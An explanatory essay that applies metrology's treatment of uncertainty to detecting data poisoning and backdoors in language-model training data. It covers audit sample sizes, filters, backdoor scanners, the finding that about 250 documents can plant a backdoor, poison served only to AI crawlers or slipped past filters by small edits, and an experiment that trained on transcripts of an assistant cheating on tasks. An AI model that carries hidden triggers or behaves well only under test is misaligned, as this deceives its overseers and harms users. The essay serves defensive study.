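Laboratories' results often differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Metrologists call this excess scatter dark uncertainty because its causes are unidentified. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, warn chip manufacturers against ignoring it. They re-examined measurements of a line's width made by three methods. Transmission electron microscopy gave 12.9 ± 0.3 nm, scanning electron microscopy 13.4 ± 0.2 nm, and X-ray scattering 12.6 ± 0.3 nm, all at 95% coverage.

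An analyst who assumed that all three were unbiased measurements of the same width would take a weighted average and get 13.1 ± 0.15 nm. That would appear to meet the industry's target of ± 0.17 nm for 2028. But the last two results differ by 0.8 nm and have an E_n score of 2.2, so they cannot both be right within their stated uncertainties. Dixson and colleagues instead used a random effects model:

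xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

Each result xᵢ is the sum of the true width μ, a hidden error λᵢ specific to that method, and an error εᵢ that the stated uncertainty covers. The standard deviation of the hidden errors, called the dark uncertainty, is estimated at 0.5 nm. This estimate is imprecise because there are only three results, and its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 nm. The consensus width is 13.0 ± 0.8 nm, with an uncertainty about five times that of the simple average.

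Estimates of a corpus's quality could easily have the same problem. Suppose three teams measure the share of machine-written pages in one corpus and report 4%, 7% and 11%, each with a sampling uncertainty of half a percentage point. Their detectors are probably responding to different things, and averaging the figures would hide this. Even if the figures agreed, they could all be wrong in the same way. Dixson and colleagues stress that comparing results cannot reveal an error common to all of them.

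### Three comparisons for training data

A developer can compare snapshots of one page from different dates. For example, an archived copy of the page about the bay might warn of winter currents, while the copy in the latest crawl calls the bay safe all year. The comparison can reveal that someone has bought a lapsed domain, vandalised an article or added a comment. It misses pages that were false from their first capture, and it doesn't work on new pages. It also produces many false alarms, because web pages often change for innocent reasons. The developer could start with pages that changed soon after their domain got a new owner.

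Two crawlers can also fetch the same page within minutes of each other, as satellites view the same patch of sea. One should identify itself as an AI crawler, and the other should look like an ordinary visitor. Zhang and colleagues describe a data-poisoning service called Poison Fountain, which supplies faulty text and code. Website operators configure their servers to send its output only to suspected AI crawlers, so human visitors still see the normal page. Comparing the two copies would expose the substitution, but not a false claim shown to every visitor.

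The crawls being compared have to be independent. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies all of the documents in two large corpora, FineWeb and DCLM, and 97% of those in Dolma 3. Agreement among the three corpora about a page is therefore little better as evidence than agreement among the older solar instruments.

A third option is for an auditor to train two small models, one on a fixed reference set and the other on the same set plus a batch of new data, and then ask both the same questions. This measures the new data's effect without anyone having to read the data. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the smallest model trained on only about 2.6 billion tokens, which takes one modern AI chip a few hours. But the smallest share of planted text shifted that model's preference by three percentage points, so the test would have to be very sensitive.

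If the answers are independent, the difference between two models' scores has a standard uncertainty of about √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n) for n questions. Reducing this to one percentage point, so that a three-point shift stands out, would take about 5,000 questions. The auditor should also train the reference model several times from different random starting points to measure how much its scores vary on the same data.

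Retraining can reveal only the effects that someone tests for. Questions about cars will not show that a model gives false answers about vaccines, and a backdoor will probably stay hidden unless one of the questions contains its trigger.

### How many documents an auditor must read

Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents, about the number that can be enough for a backdoor, in a corpus of a billion. An auditor draws n documents at random. The chance of missing all the poisoned ones is

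(1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this must fall to 0.05, which gives

n ≈ ln(20) × 1,000,000,000 / 250 ≈ 12 million

At two minutes per document, that is 400,000 hours of reading, or more than 200 years of full-time work for one person. The auditor also has to recognise a poisoned document when reading it, and one who recognises only half of poisoned documents has to read about 24 million documents.

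Language models can read faster than people, but they may miss the faults. Zhang and colleagues had three people examine 322 texts and code files from Poison Fountain for invented facts, misused software functions and broken logic. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Six language models applied the same criteria, and their agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

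Random sampling works much better for widespread faults. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents and finds no case of some fault can be 95% confident that the fault affects less than 0.03% of the corpus. But 0.03% of a billion documents is 300,000, so the same audit provides almost no assurance about an attack that needs 250 documents.

Provenance can reduce the work by showing where to look. Suppose the records identify 10 million documents from pages that accept anonymous comments, and 200 of the 250 poisoned documents are among them. The auditor then needs to read about 150,000 documents from that group, which would take one person about three years.

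Automatic filters can search the whole corpus, but false alarms are a serious problem when poison is rare. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents will flag about a million of them. If it also catches 90% of the poison, the flagged documents will include 225 poisoned ones, with about 4,400 clean documents for each. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports the same problem in collections that chatbots search for answers, where false alerts outnumber real detections of rare attacks unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

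Even so, such a filter would greatly reduce an auditor's reading. By sampling only flagged documents, the auditor would need to read about 13,000 instead of 12 million for the same 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one. One person could read 13,000 documents in about three months.

A second filter with the same false-alarm rate would reduce the million false alarms to about 1,000 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but they may well be related. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for images and captions that ranks each example by six internal signals. The filter removed 5–10% of the examples in clean collections from a single source and 20% in a clean mixture of two sources. Some clean examples ranked high on several signals at once, so requiring the signals to agree did not eliminate the false alarms.

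### Decision rules and guard bands

Metrologists face a milder version of this problem when they test a product against a limit, because an uncertain measurement can lead them to accept a bad item or reject a good one. JCGM 106, the Joint Committee's guide to conformity assessment, explains how to set a decision rule that controls both risks. One common method is a guard band, a safety margin between the limit the product must meet and the stricter limit the tester applies.

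Suppose a developer requires that no more than 2% of extracted texts contain leftover advertising. Staff check 2,500 texts and find advertising in 1.6%, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points. Using a guard band of that width, they accept the batch if the measured share is below 1.5% and reject it if the share is above 2.5%. Since 1.6% lies between these limits, it makes sense to check more texts. If they check 10,000 and still find advertising in 1.6%, the uncertainty falls to 0.25 points and the batch passes, because 1.6% is below the new acceptance limit of 1.75%.

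This works for leftover advertising because a sample of a few thousand can measure a share of 2%. A tolerable share of poison might be below 250 in a billion, far too small for the developer to measure with an ordinary sample. The developer then has to apply the rule to individual documents, and needs to know the chance that a flagged document is really poisoned. JCGM 106 can account for this because it combines the measurement with what the tester already knows about the production process. When nearly all items are good, many of those that fail a test may be good as well.

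The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged document. Deleting the flagged pile would remove only 0.1% of the corpus. The pile holds 4,400 clean documents for each poisoned one, so deletion is worthwhile if keeping a poisoned document would do more than 4,400 times as much harm as losing a clean one. A backdoor could plausibly do that much harm, but the developer should check that the filter does not mostly delete one dialect or subject. Accusing a website's owner or scrapping a trained model requires much stronger evidence, so for those decisions the guard band should be on the other side of the limit.

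Deletion would still leave the 25 poisoned documents that the filter missed. The 90% detection rate is also an assumption, and in practice such figures come from tests on known attacks.

### Poison in corpora

Developers' existing filters are poor at finding poison. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filtering pipeline of StarCoder2, a model for writing software. The pipeline accepted 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, even though 66.5% of the poisoned samples that people examined had defects. These quality filters check a document's form, but most of the defects were in the code's meaning.

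The same researchers tested the output of crawler traps, programs that keep AI crawlers busy with endless pages of generated nonsense. Text filters accepted 16.4% of one trap's unmodified output, but 91.9% after a trivial change in punctuation. A filter's success against today's nonsense therefore does not reliably predict its success against an attacker who adapts.

### Backdoors in models

Another approach is to examine the finished model. Ordinary malware scanners don't help because, as Microsoft points out, a backdoored model does not run malicious code.

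Microsoft's scanner, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and according to the same paper, the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

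These are good results, but the sample of clean models is small. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. If a company scanned 1,000 models and ten were poisoned, it would find about nine of them. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also have to investigate about 50 clean models.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) offers even less evidence. Its method checks whether the meaning of a model's answers departs from a baseline. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but it tested only one backdoored model and calls for larger trials on several models and types of backdoor.

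It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates than to find its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors used the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models to recognise imminent misbehaviour, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these detectors had no information about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. The internal features that detected a trigger did not always control the resulting behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily have disabled the backdoor.

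An auditor may be able to find poisoned documents with only a rough idea of the backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts similar to a trigger. On a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger contained the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor could search the training data for such phrases and read the documents that contain them.

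Repeating a test does not always make it more reliable. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed other models. It missed seven poisoned updates, mostly because the summary contained only one or two lines of evidence, and wrongly flagged 12 clean ones. It reviewed seven of those 12 again under different instructions and flagged five of them again. In metrological terms, most of the error was systematic, so averaging many reviews would not remove it.

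### Tracing an output to its training text

When a model gives a suspicious answer, a developer can look for its source. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match an answer word for word. It covers trillions of tokens and returns results within seconds. If a model's answer included the claim that the bay was safe all year, the developer could find documents with the same wording and use the provenance records to see where they came from.

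OLMoTrace is a search tool, not a poison detector, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate comparable to those above. It needs access to the full training data, which most companies keep private, and it misses documents that make the same claim in different words. A match doesn't prove the document caused the answer, because a common phrase may appear in thousands of harmless pages.

Influence methods estimate how much each training document changed a particular answer. Google researchers tested one, TrackStar, on a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. TrackStar was better than earlier influence methods at finding documents that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding documents that stated the relevant fact. The most influential documents often did not state the answer, so a developer who deleted only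 the pages containing a false claim might leave other documents in the corpus that led the model to make it.

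## Why deliberate poisoning differs from measurement error

Metrologists developed check standards, comparisons and sampling to find faults that nobody intended. When they use these methods, they can usually assume four things:

- A tiny share of bad data has a tiny effect.
- Good data dilute bad data.
- Errors do not respond to the check.
- Good behaviour under test predicts good behaviour in use.

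All four are reasonable for a drifting thermometer, but they can fail when somebody has chosen the errors on purpose.

### A tiny share can be enough

If one reading in an average of 10,000 sea temperatures is wrong by 3 °C, the average shifts by 0.0003 °C, too little to notice. If training worked the same way, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, and large models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text. Earlier studies of pretraining often assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1% of the data, which is an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to control when the model is large.

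Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computing power. The other half, which included only the two smaller sizes, trained on either half or double that amount. The data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each data set and trained every combination of model size, data set size and number of poisoned documents three times.

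The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' perplexity, which is high when the words are improbable. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text was noticeably damaged.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect was weakest in the smallest model, whereas an effect proportional to the share of poisoned tokens would have been about 22 times weaker in the largest model than in the smallest. Charts published by Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, show perplexity rising by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to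 500 in the other three.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

A likely reason is that a backdoor adds a separate rule rather than shifting an average. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they do not contradict the rule. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

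Even an imperfect filter might help a defender. Removing 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work in these experiments, although an attacker who expected the filter could plant more.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few behaviours and that more complicated ones might need more poison. They also report that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that backdoors from pretraining can outlast clean later training and that capability tests on clean inputs do not reveal them.

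### Clean data can strengthen the poison

In those experiments, clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which clean data made a backdoor possible.

Researchers told a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another copy's habits from such output, even when the text has nothing to do with the habit. But a fresh copy trained on these examples never answered in German.

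The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none. The extra training time does not explain this, because training for as long on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German. Even 20 times as many poisoned examples produced German at most 4% of the time.

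Three other experiments had similar results. The table gives the share of responses that showed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Training examples | Behaviour tested | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic names of birds | Writing as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Transcripts of an assistant cheating on small tasks | Misaligned answers, which conflict with what developers and users want | 6.7% | 15.7% |
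| Images of digits with a mark in the corner | Reading other marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The cheating transcripts came with a prompt that openly asked for cheating, and this prompt acted as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 970 examples, so the 20% poisoned mixture in the table contained about a fifth as many poisoned examples as the purely poisoned set, yet it had the stronger effect. Under an ordinary prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about as often as it had before the training.

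The explanation they propose is that clean data resolve an ambiguity. Every poisoned example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so the German habit could belong with either. Training mostly links it to the lists, which do not appear in ordinary conversation, and the habit stays hidden. The clean examples show lists without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple statistical model gives

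L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here L is the share of the habit that the new model shows when the trigger is present, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they are of exactly the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

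With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula also explains why a minimum amount of poison is necessary. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays below 7% however much clean data the developer adds. But the formula does not explain why, in some experiments, a large enough quantity of poison worked without clean data.

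Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and they studied fine-tuning but not the pretraining of language models. They also cite studies in which clean data weakened the poison. So a developer cannot tell in advance whether more clean data will help, do nothing or make matters worse.

Deliberate poisoning undermines the practice of certifying each item separately. A laboratory can certify a gauge block without considering the customer's other equipment. But an auditor who trains a small model on one supplier's data may find nothing wrong, even though the same data could create a backdoor when the developer adds a second supplier's. The auditor would have to test the final mixture and retest it whenever it changed. Clarke and colleagues suggest that developers could also remove features that reveal the source, such as a distinctive template, before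 mixing, but they have not tested this.

### Attackers adapt to the check

A thermometer drifts in the same way whether or not anyone plans to check it, but an attacker who knows what a filter looks for can choose poisoned data that it misses. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

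A detection rate measured on known attacks can overstate how well a filter will work against an attacker. Suppose a filter catches 99% of one kind of poison and 20% of another. If the two kinds were accidental faults and equally common, it would catch about 60% of them. But an attacker who can choose may use only the second kind, so the developer should plan for a detection rate of 20%, or less if there is a kind of poison that nobody has tested.

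Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender decides how to inspect them. To use this advantage, a developer needs to keep the original data, with dates and hashes, and search it again whenever a better check appears. Keeping some checks secret also helps, much as organisers of laboratory comparisons withhold the reference value until everyone has reported.

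### Passing the test and failing in use

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a product that performed well only when tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

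The laboratory instruments could measure the exhaust accurately, with a perfect chain of calibrations, and the results could still mislead regulators. The measurand was the car's emissions during the test, but regulators wanted to know its emissions on the road. The two had always been assumed to be close, and the software made them differ.

DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators learned of Volkswagen's software after independent analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then wrote to manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for such devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act*. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

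A backdoor also makes behaviour depend on a signal, but testing in ordinary use is much less likely to expose it than it was to expose Volkswagen's software. That software cut emissions only when it detected a test, so the cars polluted on every ordinary journey, and anyone who measured their exhaust on the road could discover the problem. A backdoored model misbehaves when its trigger appears, which is rare even in ordinary use. If the trigger appeared in one request in 10 million, an auditor would have to examine about 30 million real requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

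### How legal metrology deals with cheats

Metrologists have also dealt with cheats for centuries. Legal metrology covers measurements that the law regulates, such as those made by shop scales, fuel pumps and electricity meters. The owner of a fuel pump profits when it delivers less fuel than it displays, so inspectors cannot assume that its errors are accidental. They have several safeguards, some of which would work for training data.

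Of the safeguards used in measurement, seals apply best to training data. An inspector seals the parts of a fuel pump that control its accuracy, and a broken seal shows that someone may have adjusted them. Hashes and signatures do the same job for data, and they too can reveal only changes made after the inspection.

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of scale, an authority usually has to examine a specimen and approve the design, a process called type approval. Assessors could approve each version of an extraction or filtering program in the same way. Type approval works less well for trained models. All copies of a trained model are identical, which is an advantage over scales, but each training run produces a new model, and no assessor can take it apart and say what every part is for.

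Most modern instruments contain software, so inspectors may also check that the approved version is running and review a log of changes to its settings. Attestations could provide the same evidence for a data pipeline. They would show that the approved filter had run on the corpus, but not that the filter had caught the poison.

Instruments also need inspection after they enter service, preferably without warning. A dishonest owner could program a fuel pump to give full measure only at the volumes inspectors usually draw, so a careful inspector varies the volume. An auditor can also vary the questions they ask a model, but there are far more possible triggers than volumes of fuel. Unannounced inspection would be more useful for the training pipeline, where it could reveal that a company had switched off a filter or used undeclared data.

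These safeguards also depend on punishment. Regulators can trace a fuel pump to its owner and take away the owner's licence, but they may be unable to identify somebody who plants a false comment on a web page. They can therefore rarely deter the attacker, although they can make AI developers take more care.

### Securing the calibration chain

An attacker could also target the calibrations. Shah, McIntee and colleagues (2019) complained in *Secure Calibration for Safety-Critical IoT* that the existing process for verifying calibrations had no threat model, which is an account of who might attack a system and how. Staff checked paper datasheets by hand, and anyone in the chain could introduce false values. When a laboratory discovered a fault in a reference instrument, the instruments calibrated against it kept their wrong settings until their next calibration.

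They propose a shared digital register of signed calibration records. Before an operation, a hospital could verify the calibration of a surgical robot's sensors all the way back to the national measurement institute. A laboratory that found a fault could revoke a record, and everyone further down the chain would learn of it at their next check. Information would also flow only from the institute's standards down to the working instruments, so someone who took over a factory sensor could not alter the references above it and could do only local damage.

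Revocation would be valuable for training data because one notice could alert every developer whose records included a website found to be poisoned. But if a developer had already trained a model on the site's pages, acting on the notice would cost far more than recalibrating a thermometer.

The one-way rule is harder to follow. Developers often train their quality filters on web text and then use them to judge other web text, so an attacker may be able to influence the filter as well as the data it checks. A developer could reduce this risk by training filters only on a small collection that people have reviewed, and by blocking automatic additions to it. But the register that Shah and colleagues describe also needs a trusted starting point, and web text has no equivalent of the national institutes that provide one for calibration.

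### Guarantees for the worst case

These safeguards make an attack harder, but they do not limit what an undetected attack can do. Neither does an uncertainty budget, because it describes likely errors, and an attacker can pick an unlikely one. Some computer scientists have therefore looked for worst-case guarantees, which are proofs that no attack below a certain size can change a particular answer.

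The simplest method is to partition the data and take a vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set it out for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of, say, 1,000 groups. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move it by adding others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
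3. All 1,000 models classify each new input, and the category with the most votes wins.

An added example enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. This is true even if a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on that group. Suppose 700 models classify a photograph as a ship and 300 as a lighthouse. Each model that the attacker turns takes a vote from "ship" and gives it to "lighthouse", which narrows the gap by two:

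(700 − 300) / 2 = 200

After 200 such changes, the vote is tied at 500 to 500, so the guarantee covers exactly 200 or 199 poisoned examples, depending on which category wins a tie. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one version and inserts another, which may fall into a different group. The guarantee therefore covers only about 100 altered examples.

The developer does not need clean data to start with, because the answer is the same with up to 199 poisoned examples as it would have been without them. The proof also does not rely on any of the four assumptions at the start of this section. It depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and it holds however those examples interact with clean data, even if the attacker knows the whole method. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning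 Attacks* (2023), the proof also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

The proof does not show that the answer is right, since 700 models can have the same error that nobody planted. The developer also has to judge whether an attacker could place more than 200 examples. That judgement depends on the inclusion probability and the number of attempts, which nobody knows well.

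### What the guarantees cost

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it is weaker than one trained on all of it. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives how many insertions or deletions the method could withstand for at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly.

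| Data | Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None, since most answers were wrong |

Models can easily learn digits from a few examples, so their vote stays accurate. For photographs, using more models worsened the accuracy and the guarantee. A cleverer method may not help much. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partitioning and voting gives protection within a constant factor of the best possible, as long as each model needs as few examples as possible to learn.

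This defense would have severe drawbacks for a large language model. Dividing FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens among 1,000 models leaves 15 billion for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 750 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models would have too little text to learn from. Every answer would also require running all 1,000 models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need about 500 models, even if they would all agree without the poison. Language models also tend to phrase the same answer in different ways, which splits the vote.

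Most recent progress still concerns classifiers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models' internals to calculate how well a vote among them withstands false labels. This can improve on the basic proof, which has to assume that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cite work from 2025 that proves limits for particular kinds of model, such as those that learn from networks of connected items. Their own, more general framework trains on random samples of the data with random noise added, and its guarantees depend on how many examples an attacker changes and by how much. But it assumes that the attacker can only alter existing examples, whereas someone who poisons the web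 can add new ones.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to models that write text. It distinguishes a guarantee that the output will not change at all from a guarantee that the output will not become a particular harmful one. The second is often more useful, because a change of wording can be harmless.

In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the copies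 in parallel would remove most of the delay. Training only the last three layers of each copy made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Guaranteeing the exact wording is much harder. In a test with 20 copies and up to nine poisoned examples, the best method could guarantee even the first token for only 42–62% of prompts, depending on the model. Voting can still help without a guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data, far more than any proof for 20 copies could cover, the most effective attack succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% of the time against the vote.

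These results apply only to fine-tuning data. All 500 copies in the largest test started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from its pretraining data could affect every vote. In metrology, this would be a common error, which voting among the copies cannot remove.
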